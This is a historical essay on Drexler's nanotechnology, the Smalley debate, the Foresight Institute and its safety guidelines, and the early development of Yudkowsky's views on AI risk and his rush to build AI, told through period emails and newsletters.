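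Minsky said that he and Drexler had both had trouble with the academic establishment, where many colleagues objected that quantum uncertainty would make atoms impossible to place. He argued that quantum mechanics makes atoms stable. If electrons circled a nucleus like planets, passing atoms would disturb their orbits and matter would break up. But quantum mechanics allows an atom only certain states, so it stays unchanged until something makes it jump from one to another. Minsky called this "Quantum Certainty" and pointed out that it allows molecules to last for billions of years.

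He was right that quantum mechanics makes molecules stable. But a machine for making things has to change molecules as well as keep them intact, and stability does not guarantee that a reaction will go as its designer wants. He also said that most arguments against nanotechnology are "arguments against life itself", since cells are full of tiny machines. This counters the claim that molecular machines are impossible, but it is much less useful in defending diamond machines that work without water, because no living thing contains one.

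Minsky said little about danger. When someone asked whether nanotechnology would develop a hacker culture, he replied that there were "glorious prospects" and "dreadful prospects". He said society would have to find a way to catch malicious people before they did much harm, and might have to give up privacy to do it. He jokingly wondered how many quasars were science-fair projects that had got out of hand. He also expected people to move their minds into better brains, and borrowed Vinge's word "singularity" for the period when this would happen. He did not mention his 1984 warning, which he had also left out of the foreword to *Engines of Creation*.

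### A credential and a hearing

Minsky also endorsed *Nanosystems* in a blurb, calling it a start for "the next century of engineering". The Association of American Publishers named it the best computer science book of 1992. Drexler's MIT doctorate was in Media Arts and Sciences and the prize was for computer science, so neither meant that chemists had approved his chemistry.

In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to testify at a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes the hearing as the most visible discussion of nanotechnology in Congress until then. Drexler told the senators that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner and more efficient than any existing form of manufacturing, and Gore was enthusiastic. The doctorate surely helped, but it was probably not the main reason for the invitation, since *Engines*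 had already made Drexler well known.

McCray also describes how scientists worked to separate their research from Drexler's forecasts. In the mid-1990s the engineer Mihail Roco began promoting a more conventional research programme, and President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. By 2004 federal agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology. Drexler had helped win attention for the subject, but the money went to other people, nearly all of it for new materials, electronics and other work that did not involve assemblers.

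MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported a speech in which Drexler told a room of researchers that his mentor Minsky "advocated rudeness as a means of promoting scientific progress". Drexler then attacked his critics and said there was no real controversy over who was right. George Whitesides, a leading Harvard chemist, told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had not grown since the beginning and, if anything, had declined. Minsky could get away with being rude about AI because he had helped found the field, but the same manner probably harmed Drexler, who was trying to persuade chemists from outside chemistry.

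### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms. According to Ed Regis's book *Nano*, which Caltech's magazine later quoted, Smalley used to describe himself as "a fan of Eric" and gave copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. But in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible.

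He gave two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that each atom in a chemical reaction responds to all the atoms near it, so an assembler would have to control many of them at once. It would need a separate finger for each, and there would not be enough room because the fingers are also made of atoms. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that atoms would stick to the fingers, so the assembler often could not let go of an atom in the right place. Garfinkel had written something close to this second argument eleven years earlier.

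Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can hold one still and bring the other to it with a single tool. The machine doesn't need to grip every atom, because the nearby atoms are already bonded in place. They accepted that some atoms would stick to some tools, but not that this would happen with every tool and every reaction. Their best example was the ribosome, which could not build proteins if either problem were fundamental.

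This refuted Smalley's claim as he had stated it. Drexler had never proposed an assembler with a finger for every atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the phrase "universal assembler" does not appear in *Nanosystems*. In two open letters in 2003, Drexler complained that Smalley was misrepresenting him.

Smalley then switched to a stronger argument. In *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, he agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. He added that enzymes need water, and that living things, for all their variety, cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler's machines could therefore make only the sort of materials found in living things if they worked like enzymes, and if they worked in some other way, ribosomes were not evidence that they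 were possible.

Drexler had part of an answer, since the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents, so water is not always necessary. But those enzymes still came from living cells, and they did not make diamond. In the exchange itself, Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, which describes machines that guide reactions by position without enzymes or solvents. He wrote that positional control prevents most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules never meet. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but somebody still had to show by experiment that enough of the desired reactions would work.

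Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". Minsky had praised construction toys for creating a very similar artificial world, in which everything works as it should, and he loved nanotechnology for the same quality, which Smalley distrusted.

Smalley also worried about the effect of Drexler's warnings on the public. After visiting a school, he found that nearly half of the pupils' essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most of the writers were frightened of them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Drexler thought that Smalley's arguments confused the discussion of real security risks. Both men had practical reasons to care whether assemblers were possible, though these concerns were not evidence either way. Smalley wanted public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler wanted people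 to prepare for assemblers.

Smalley died in 2005. Drexler reprinted the exchange in the 2007 edition of his book, *Engines of Creation 2*, with an analysis by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who judged that Drexler had won. Others were less impressed with either side. Steven Edwards, in *The Nanotech Pioneers*, complained that *Nanosystems* contains no blueprint for an assembler. Drexler estimated that its arm would contain four million atoms, but did not specify which atoms or how to join them.

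### The 2006 review and the experiments since

The US National Academies considered the question in their 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The reviewers accepted that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing systems might perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. They also could not say which line of research would lead to such systems. They recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models".

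The reviewers did not accept Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible, but they were also unwilling to treat Drexler's figures as forecasts. Drexler had always described his designs as demonstrations of what was possible, so the review did not contradict him on that point. But it undermined his more confident statements, such as his 2003 claim that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", because that scrutiny was of calculations and there were still few experiments in 2006.

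The most relevant experiments move single atoms with a very fine needle. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on a sheet of nickel cooled almost to absolute zero. Xenon hardly forms bonds, so this involved little chemistry. In 2003, the year of the final exchange with Smalley, a Japanese group used a needle to pull individual silicon atoms out of a surface and put silicon atoms back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important results in the field. It showed that mechanical force could break and form strong bonds at a chosen place, and that atoms do not always stick to the tool.

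Progress since then has been slow. In 2008, a theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but no published experiment has directly followed it up. Rintamaki lists five milestones: any mechanically guided chemistry, a three-dimensional structure made this way, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. By 2024 researchers had clearly reached only the first. As of late 2026 nobody has built an assembler, and no experiment has come near the rates in *Nanosystems*. Drexler was still working on design in October 2024, when he released free software for modelling molecular machines.

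Biochemists have gone much further along the route Drexler proposed in 1981. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI program that predicts how proteins fold. But nobody has yet used designed proteins to build the tougher machines of Drexler's next stage.

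## The Foresight Institute and the people it brought together, 1986 to 2000

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, when *Engines of Creation* came out. Drexler argued in the book that people needed time to prepare for assemblers and thinking machines, and he and Peterson meant the institute to help them prepare. The institute operated from a post office box in Palo Alto, California, and anyone who gave twenty-five dollars received its newsletter.

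### Advisers and conferences

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) gives the goal as "preparing for future technologies", which was broad enough to include AI. The directors were Drexler, who was president, Peterson, who edited the newsletter, and James Bennett, who had co-founded a rocket company. The four advisers were Minsky, the Columbia physicist Gerald Feinberg, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, and Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*. None of the advisers was a chemist, although Drexler most needed to convince chemists.

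Kantrowitz had chaired the L5 Society for years, but he was better known for proposing a "science court", in which experts on each side of a technical dispute would question each other before impartial judges. The judges would rule only on the facts and leave policy to politicians. Drexler had adopted the idea in *Engines* because he thought governments would handle dangerous technologies badly if they could not tell which claims about them were true.

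The institute held its first conference on 27–29 October 1989. The organisers had planned to hold it at Stanford but moved it to a hotel in Palo Alto after an earthquake ten days beforehand. *1989*, the Foresight Institute's retrospective on the meeting, reports 150 invited attendees from three continents, including researchers from IBM, Bell Labs and DuPont. Most of the talks were about current work in protein design, microscopy and electronics. This suited Drexler, who wanted working scientists to see their results as steps toward assemblers, though those who attended did not necessarily agree with him.

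The programme also covered nanotechnology's consequences. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox who had helped invent public-key cryptography, spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and Kantrowitz argued for open rather than classified research. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors, and admitted he had trouble imagining it. Joy publicly warned about self-replicating technologies in 2000, more than ten years after he appeared on this programme with Drexler and Merkle.

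The institute held a second invitation-only meeting in 1991, and in November 1992 it opened a conference to investors, students and policymakers. It later held smaller gatherings for Senior Associates, members who had promised five years of support. People who knew each other from email could spend a weekend there talking about nanotechnology, computer security or life extension.

### What Minsky did for the institute

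In the same 1988 newsletter, Peterson thanked Feinberg for talking to the press, Brand for spreading the word, and Minsky "for encouragement". The records of the next twelve years suggest that Minsky was useful to the institute mainly because he was famous and willing to be associated with it. When he won a $318,000 award in Japan for his work on AI, the Foresight Institute reminded readers in *Minsky Wins Japan Prize* (1990) that he was one of its advisers.

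In 1993 Minsky was also one of eleven judges for the first Feynman Prize, which the institute had set up to draw young researchers into nanotechnology. The $5,000 prize went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech who had modelled a molecular tool for removing hydrogen atoms (Foresight Institute, 1993). But Minsky did not speak at the institute's 1989 conference or take part in the 1999 workshop that drafted the institute's safety rules.

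Minsky's fullest recorded contribution is *Virtual Molecular Reality*, his talk at the 1992 conference. When someone asked whether people were going to become a new form of life, he said, "Yes, indeed." He talked about replacing hearts and moving minds into better brains, and then stopped, "for fear of scaring away the potential nanotechnology research sponsors in this audience". He was at least partly joking, but the remark is a rare record of someone in this circle choosing his words about the future of minds with nanotechnology's funding in mind. He was holding back more of his hopes, and nothing in the talk suggests that he was suppressing a warning.

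Minsky went further two years later in a *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely, and that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children. This is compatible with his 1984 warning, which was about powerful machines that people build carelessly. Still, anyone who knew Minsky only from what he said and wrote for this audience in the 1990s would have thought he looked forward to intelligent machines taking over.

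### Xanadu, Hanson and the computing markets

The people around Drexler in California included the programmers of Project Xanadu, which Ted Nelson had begun in 1960. Nelson invented the word "hypertext" for documents joined by links. In Xanadu, links would work in both directions, and any reader could attach a criticism that later readers would find. Links on the World Wide Web run one way, so someone reading a false claim sees no sign of a refutation on another site. Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines* to the idea behind Xanadu. He hoped that bad arguments about nanotechnology and AI would be abandoned sooner if readers could see the refutations of every published claim.

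Autodesk, a software company, bought 80 per cent of Xanadu's operating company in 1988. Autodesk's chairman told the institute that Drexler's chapter had helped persuade the company to buy it. The programmers promised a product within eighteen months, but Autodesk gave up on the project in 1992 without releasing one. The hope was also too simple, because readers who find a disagreement through a two-way link still have to work out who is right.

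Robin Hanson came to this group in 1984, when he moved to California after taking master's degrees in physics and philosophy of science at Chicago. He went on to work on AI at Lockheed and NASA, and later became an economist. Through the Xanadu circle he met Drexler, who showed him an early draft of *Engines*. Hanson is one of the few people known to have been in both this circle in the mid-1980s and the debates about AI risk twenty years later.

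Like Kantrowitz and Nelson, Hanson wanted better ways of settling factual disputes, and he proposed betting on them. If a ticket that pays a dollar when a prediction comes true sells for thirty cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent. People who know better can make money by correcting the price. In 1990 he set up such a market inside Xanadu, where staff bet on whether cold fusion was real. These markets work best on questions that somebody will settle soon, and are much less useful for human extinction because nobody could collect the winnings.

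Mark Miller was another member of the Xanadu group, and his 1988 papers with Drexler reflect the same thinking. Their proposal for markets inside computers was partly a plan for controlling AI, but it also had to work as ordinary software. The third paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, explains how programs might share a processor by bidding for it. Each program's bid rises automatically while it waits, so even a poor program eventually gets a turn. The system also deletes stored data that nobody will pay to keep.

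According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), the economist Don Lavoie of George Mason University visited Miller and Drexler with two graduate students, then started a group that used Miller and Drexler's methods to model how money emerges from barter. Miller gave away forty sets of his and Drexler's papers to interested members. The newsletter recommended the papers for running computers with a trillion processors, but did not mention that they might help keep AI in check.

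### From sci.nanotech to the Extropians

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, ran the discussion group sci.nanotech on Usenet, a network of online bulletin boards that came before the Web. He checked messages before they appeared. He also posted the institute's newsletters to the group, so readers at universities and technology companies could follow Foresight without joining it or living in California.

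The Extropians' email list, a more argumentative forum, opened in 1991. Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, an American who became a law professor, had started the magazine *Extropy* in Los Angeles three years earlier. Most of its readers, the Extropians, trusted markets more than governments. Hanson and many others from Xanadu joined the list when it began. Nick Bostrom joined in 1995, in his early twenties, and learned there about cryonics, AI and uploading, which means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. Yudkowsky became a frequent contributor as a teenager.

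*Marvin Minsky*, an encyclopedia entry, lists him on the Extropy Institute's Council of Advisors and on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, a cryonics organisation. Three such groups shared Minsky, which shows how few famous scientists they could call on. These roles do not show that he took part in the list's debates or that its members had read his 1984 warning.

Hanson's article *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy* in 1994, came out of this community. He argued that engineers might copy human brains before anyone understood how thought works. An employer could then copy a skilled worker for little more than the price of a computer, and competition would push wages down toward the cost of running another copy. Drexler had used the same premise in *Engines*, and Hanson had seen a draft. But Hans Moravec had also described uploading at length in *Mind Children* (1988), so Hanson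 had at least two possible sources. The economic argument was his own, and it described how machines could displace people through ordinary hiring, without a hostile machine or a tyrannical state.

### *Great Mambo Chicken*

Many people who never met anyone in this circle learned of it from *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), by the American science writer Ed Regis. The title refers to chickens that scientists raised in a centrifuge, where the extra weight made them unusually strong. Regis visited people with enormous technical ambitions, including a man building his own crewed rocket, the organisers of the L5 Society, Drexler, and Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity and was not troubled by the prospect.

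He also told the story of Dora Kent, whose head Alcor's staff froze in December 1987. The county coroner suspected she was still alive when they began, and his investigators searched the building, but the staff had hidden the head and never gave it up. The Foresight Institute had sided with Alcor at the time, blaming a "grandstanding local official" in its October 1988 newsletter and asking readers to help with the legal bills.

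Regis was amused by these people but took their reasoning seriously, and he showed that they were friends who shared one outlook. He called this outlook hubris, though not quite as an insult. The book is much more about what they hoped to do than about what might go wrong, so readers would have learned that assemblers and thinking machines might be possible, but less about how these might kill everyone.

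One of those readers was Yudkowsky, who has said that he first learned about such technologies from the book when he was eleven, several years before he read the passage by Vinge that decided his career. Drexler's ideas had therefore reached him by about 1991, secondhand and in a cheerful form. This is good evidence of a link from Drexler to one of the founders of AI safety, but weak evidence that the ideas reached him as a warning.

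### The Foresight Guidelines

Members of the institute had talked about safety rules for nanotechnology since the 1980s, and some thought they were already late. In *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions*, Feinberg told Shafer (1990) that in certain areas it might already be "getting to be too late". The rules took shape at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The twelve participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Miller and Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice-president of the Extropy Institute. After Robert Freitas criticised the draft, Merkle revised it with Neil Jacobstein, who led the later discussions. Joy took part in a discussion in May 2000 and suggested that developers be required to carry insurance.

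The Foresight Institute published version 3.7 that June as the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. Its first technical rule is the strictest: artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the others use "should" or "discouraged". They ask designers to

- make each device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature
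- make replication depend on a signal broadcast from outside, so that switching off the transmitter stops it
- give devices a date on which they stop working
- keep records that allow investigators to trace any replicator
- encrypt a replicator's instructions, so that any copying error turns them into nonsense.

The encryption rule is the cleverest. A copying error in ordinary instructions may change one step and leave the rest working, and over many generations a few such errors might help a replicator survive outside the factory. Changing one digit in a well-encrypted file scrambles much of the decoded text, so a faulty copy would almost certainly fail and natural selection would have nothing to improve. Drexler had suggested vitamins and limits on copying in 1986, but he had wanted replicators to repair errors in their instructions, and encryption guards against the errors that repair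 misses.

These measures protect people against accidents. To prevent deliberate misuse, the Guidelines proposed giving development tools only to people who had agreed to the rules, and cutting off anyone who broke them from patents, technology and markets. The Guidelines declined to endorse a treaty, and so stopped well short of the moratorium that Freitas proposed in the same year. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This is a serious objection to a ban, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, which the same people would ignore at less risk to themselves.

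The drafters modeled the Guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Those rules did not require privately funded laboratories to submit their experiments for review, but many did. The comparison makes the Guidelines look better than they should, because biologists in the 1970s were regulating experiments they could already do, and the agency that wrote the rules also paid for much of the research. In 2000 nobody could build a replicator, so nobody had to change anything to comply with the Guidelines. There was a case for writing them before any company had money at stake, but writing them so early meant that nobody could find out whether they worked. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) still called the sixth version a draft.

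### How much the institute published about AI danger

The Guidelines contain no rule about machine intelligence, although Drexler had thought in 1986 that building a defence against replicators would require automated engineers. The 1989 conference covered economics, the environment and medicine, but its list of speakers shows no talk on the dangers of AI.

The longest articles in the October 1988 issue of Foresight's newsletter are about saving tissue from endangered species, progress on hypertext, and materials for molecular machines. Merkle's article on human memory comes closest to AI. It describes the work of Thomas Landauer, a psychologist who tested how much people remember of words, pictures and music. Landauer found that people store about two bits a second whatever the material, or a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime. Drexler's design for an artificial brain had allowed hundreds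 of billions of times as much. Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", if somebody knew how to organise it.

Landauer's figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and it does not measure how much computation thinking takes. But if Merkle was even roughly right, thinking machines might arrive long before assemblers, and people preparing for nanotechnology should have been preparing for thinking machines first. Merkle did not draw that conclusion. The editors still had AI in mind, since they announced in the same issue that the next one would include an article called "AI Directions".

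In the March 1990 issue, the physicist John Cramer surveyed science fiction about nanotechnology, including Theodore Sturgeon's *Microcosmic God* (1941). In that story, a scientist breeds tiny creatures far cleverer than people and forces them to invent things for him, until they build a shield he can't get through. This is a story about losing control of a superior intelligence. Cramer concluded from it that designing nanomachines is safer than letting them evolve. He also introduced readers to Vinge's Singularity, but described it as an explosion of technology in general and left out the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge expected to cause it. Cramer thought the main danger was human malice and stupidity.

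Eight months later, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) reported that Japan was planning computers that could learn and organise themselves, and added that some of this work should be useful in molecular manufacturing. The plainest statement of the fear that machines might replace people came from undergraduates in 1993. A biology teacher in Denver who had used *Engines* in a course wrote that his students wanted to know whether "we are developing successors to our own species, leading to our own extinction". He listed this among several questions, after job security and loss of control over the technology, and did not try to answer it.

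Across these four newsletters, AI usually appears as a tool for nanotechnology, and the warnings are about replicators or the people who might misuse them. This is a small sample, and members could also turn to Drexler's own chapters on AI. In these years the institute did more for AI safety by bringing people together than by anything it printed about AI. That began to change in the spring of 2000, when the programme in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) included a session on runaway AI. In the same month the institute started a news site called Nanodot, and its first post announced a paper by Yudkowsky on how to build an AI that could rewrite itself.

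## How the first singularitarians reached AI risk, 1996 to 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when the Foresight Institute's news site announced his paper on self-rewriting AI in May 2000. He called himself a singularitarian, meaning someone who works to bring about or shape the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he ran the movement's email list. Most of the account of how he came to fear AI comes from essays he wrote about a decade later, but many of his emails from the time survive and mostly support it. They show that he set out to build a superhuman AI before he worried about human extinction, and that nanotechnology first prompted that worry.

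### From nanotechnology to the singularity

Yudkowsky grew up on optimistic books about technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on the website Read the Sequences, he describes reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. Pournelle was replying to the Club of Rome, whose report *The Limits to Growth* had turned Drexler towards space settlement. Yudkowsky came away distrusting anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate the technology out of existence.

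At eleven, Yudkowsky read *Great Mambo Chicken* and thought he would work on nanotechnology when he grew up. He changed his mind in 1996, when he read page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vernor Vinge's stories. Vinge wrote that he had tried to extrapolate technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", because nobody can predict what minds greater than ours will do. Yudkowsky remembered thinking "Yep. He's right", and knowing at once how he would spend his life. He explains in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on Read the Sequences, that he then saw nanotechnology as merely a tool that a greater intelligence would produce.

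The collection includes the novel for which Minsky wrote his afterword. But Minsky's warning appeared in the novel's 1984 edition, an earlier book, so Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky does not show that Yudkowsky had read Minsky.

On 18 November 1996, at seventeen, he told the Extropians' email list about his web essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, said that the essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In that message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he set out the argument in a few lines. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, they need eighteen months of their own time, which gets shorter for everyone else as they speed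 up. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

so computing power becomes infinite three years after machines match human researchers. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day at 10¹². That is a gap of about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and he expected the Singularity in about 2025.

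No real quantity becomes infinite, and the calculation assumes that chip designers only ever wait for computers. Yudkowsky himself called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish do not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. Drexler had made the same point about replicators and a bottle of chemicals, but bacteria that outgrow the Earth are an old textbook example, so Yudkowsky may not have taken it from Drexler. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had published a similar calculation about machine researchers in 1985.

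Yudkowsky did not suggest in either message that the machines might hurt anyone. When somebody asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so a far greater intelligence would be far more moral. Minsky's warning of 1984 or Drexler's in *Engines of Creation* would have been a good reply to him in 1996, but he had either not come across them or not taken them in.

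### The debate over attack and defence

Yudkowsky dates his first doubts about his optimism to "I think, 1997 or 1998", when he noticed other enthusiasts saying that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. His description fits a discussion on the Extropians' list in August 1997. Nick Bostrom had written that the first power to develop nanotechnology would very probably gain control of the world. Carl Feynman (1997), a son of the physicist Richard Feynman, disagreed in *Goo prophylaxis*. He thought nobody could jump from ordinary chemistry to diamond machines, because proteins are only about as stiff as nylon and it takes a stiff assembler to make a stiffer one. Engineers would therefore have to climb from materials like nylon to Kevlar, then quartz, sapphire and finally diamond. Each step would need thousands of years of work by brilliant people, so nobody could do it alone and in secret.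 The world would also have practice in fighting with the weaker weapons before the strongest ones arrived.

This is a sensible account of how engineering usually goes, but it assumes that people do the work. If automated engineers thought a million times faster than people, as Drexler expected, they would do a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours.

The next day Yudkowsky argued with Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, about whether a city could survive an attack by hostile replicators. Drexler had meant active shields to solve this problem. Sandberg modelled his defence on the human body. Diamond walls with built-in intruder detectors would divide the city into compartments. If replicators got into a compartment, the defenders would turn the compartments around it into solid diamond, like scar tissue. They would then mass-produce antibodies, simple devices that stick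 to the attackers and clump them together.

Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, answered that attackers don't have to attack on the molecular scale. A city that can resist any replicator still loses if the replicators set off a nuclear bomb beside it. Attackers could also make the city's detectors useless by triggering them all at once. His main argument was that if each side destroys as much as it loses, the side with more material wins, and replicators that have already overrun the countryside have far more material than a city. Suppose the city has a thousand tons of defenders, the attackers have a million tons, and each exchange destroys a ton on both sides. After a thousand exchanges, the city has no defenders left and the attackers have lost 0.1 per cent of their material.

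Sandberg replied that the losses would not be equal. An attacking replicator has to copy itself, break through barriers and protect itself, while an antibody only has to bind to it, so antibodies would be quicker to make. If a ton of antibodies could disable a thousand tons of attackers, the same city could deal with all of them. Yudkowsky granted that it might be easier to keep a mass inert than to keep it active, and called this "a tactical advantage for defense over offense", though he still worried about explosives. He also admitted that he knew nothing about the molecular details. The dispute depended on the ratio of antibodies to attackers, which nobody could estimate, and they left it unresolved.

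Yudkowsky concluded that people should not count on beating hostile replicators, which he wrote might win on any planet, every time. He suggested moving everyone into separate space colonies before anyone released nanotechnology. Like Drexler from 1990 onwards, he was not much worried about accidents. He thought people could manage well without self-copying machines, and he feared "black goo", which somebody designs as a weapon.

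In his later essay Yudkowsky recalled people talking about "unassailable diamondoid walls". That is unfair to Sandberg, who said he had never promised an invulnerable system, only a strong enough one, though Yudkowsky may have been thinking of somebody else. But the email supports his main point. In it he says that by the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He recognised the danger through a problem that Drexler had named and publicised. This is better evidence of Drexler's influence than the copy of *Great Mambo Chicken*, because here Yudkowsky encountered the idea as a threat.

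### Why he wanted AI first

By January 1999 Yudkowsky had given up on active shields, Drexler's main defence. In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that they were "a pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but that military replicators would win "every single time". The only reasonable analysis he had seen was "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper that the physicist Mark Gubrud had given at a 1997 conference held by Foresight, whose president was Drexler. Yudkowsky took from it that nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less warning to others, and that it would give more advantage to whoever struck first. Nuclear powers might therefore attack a rival before it developed the technology.

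That November he told a fellow list member, in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)*, that he had been reading about the two world wars. He had become convinced that people would develop these weapons and use them. He no longer worried about gray goo, because he thought any half-competent designer could avoid it.

Yudkowsky's answer was to build a superhuman AI before anyone built an assembler. He laid this out at length on 1 January 2000 in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which proposed a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, becoming more intelligent each time. He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first: 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading human minds. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up. But he thought money and programmers could easily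 speed up AI, so he set a target of 2010 for it, and preferably 2005.

A year later, Yudkowsky (2001) put the argument more sharply in *Re: Active shields* by comparing two orders of events. If nanotechnology comes first, people face two risks, because a shield against replicators cannot build a safe AI. If a safe AI comes first, they face only one, because it can help them deal with nanotechnology. If people had an even chance of surviving each risk, their chance of survival would be one in four under the first order and one in two under the second.

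Two days later, in *Re: Paradox*, Yudkowsky explained why he did not expect people to have years after nanotechnology in which to learn how to make AI safe. He thought nanotechnology would produce computers thousands or millions of times as powerful as a brain, and that anyone who had one could create an AI by brute force, without understanding it. In 2001 he saw this as one of the dangers, but ten months earlier he had listed it as a fallback plan. In a message of 15 March, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted the nanocomputers as soon as possible and asked that they go to Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat, Hans Moravec and himself. He thought he could probably create an AI by brute force with 10²¹ operations a second.

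In the same message of January 2001 he gave a formula for humanity's chances:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group gets it right)

Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. His plan had a weak point, because hurrying raises the chance of finishing the AI before nanotechnology arrives but probably lowers the chance of getting it right. If Friendly AI is possible, and a careful project has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first and a 50 per cent chance of getting the AI right, humanity has a 15 per cent chance of surviving. If rushing doubles the chance of finishing first but cuts the chance of getting the AI right to 20 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 12 per cent. Yudkowsky also assumed that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first. Any real chance of surviving it weakens the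 case for hurrying.

John Marlow, a list member, thought AI offered "only certain disaster" and preferred to take his chances with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that AI was much less risky. "I think I know how to build a Friendly AI," he wrote. He added that the internet already had enough computing power to create one, so people could avoid AI only by moving the whole world backwards and keeping it there forever.

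In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky called his decision to rush a mistake and criticised how he had reached it. When he realised that he had overlooked human extinction, he thought he should have re-examined everything he had concluded while overlooking it. Instead, he kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible and found a new reason for it. That is good reason to suspect the plan, though it could still have been right. His unrevised belief that a superintelligence would be moral did the most damage, because while he held it, he saw hardly any dangers in AI itself to weigh against those of nanotechnology.

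He had not fully given it up when he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*. There he worried that the directors of a future institute might lose their nerve at the last moment and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules that restrain the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the Timelines wiki, places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003. The deadline also proved wrong, as nobody had built an assembler by 2010 or has built one since. The race that justified the hurry therefore never took place.

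### The gathering of May 2000

Yudkowsky's plan called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute", and he estimated its cost by looking at the Foresight Institute. He noted that Foresight had spent $404,000 in 1997 and had eleven staff in 1999, and he wished he could read a detailed history of its growth. He also wrote that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". These remarks are direct evidence that he wanted to imitate both Drexler and Foresight. By March 2000 he was signing his emails as a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute.

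That spring's meeting of the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates, "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", took its name from Drexler's book and ran from 19 to 21 May in Palo Alto. The invitation, which Grigg (2000) passed on in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, listed Drexler, Joy and Minsky among the expected guests. Yudkowsky's paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, had grown out of an online discussion of Vinge that Robin Hanson organised in 1998, and Yudkowsky rushed out a new version on 18 May so that people could read it before the meeting. The Foresight Institute announced the new version on the same web page as Freitas's estimate of how fast gray goo could spread, and asked participants to read or skim the estimate before they came.

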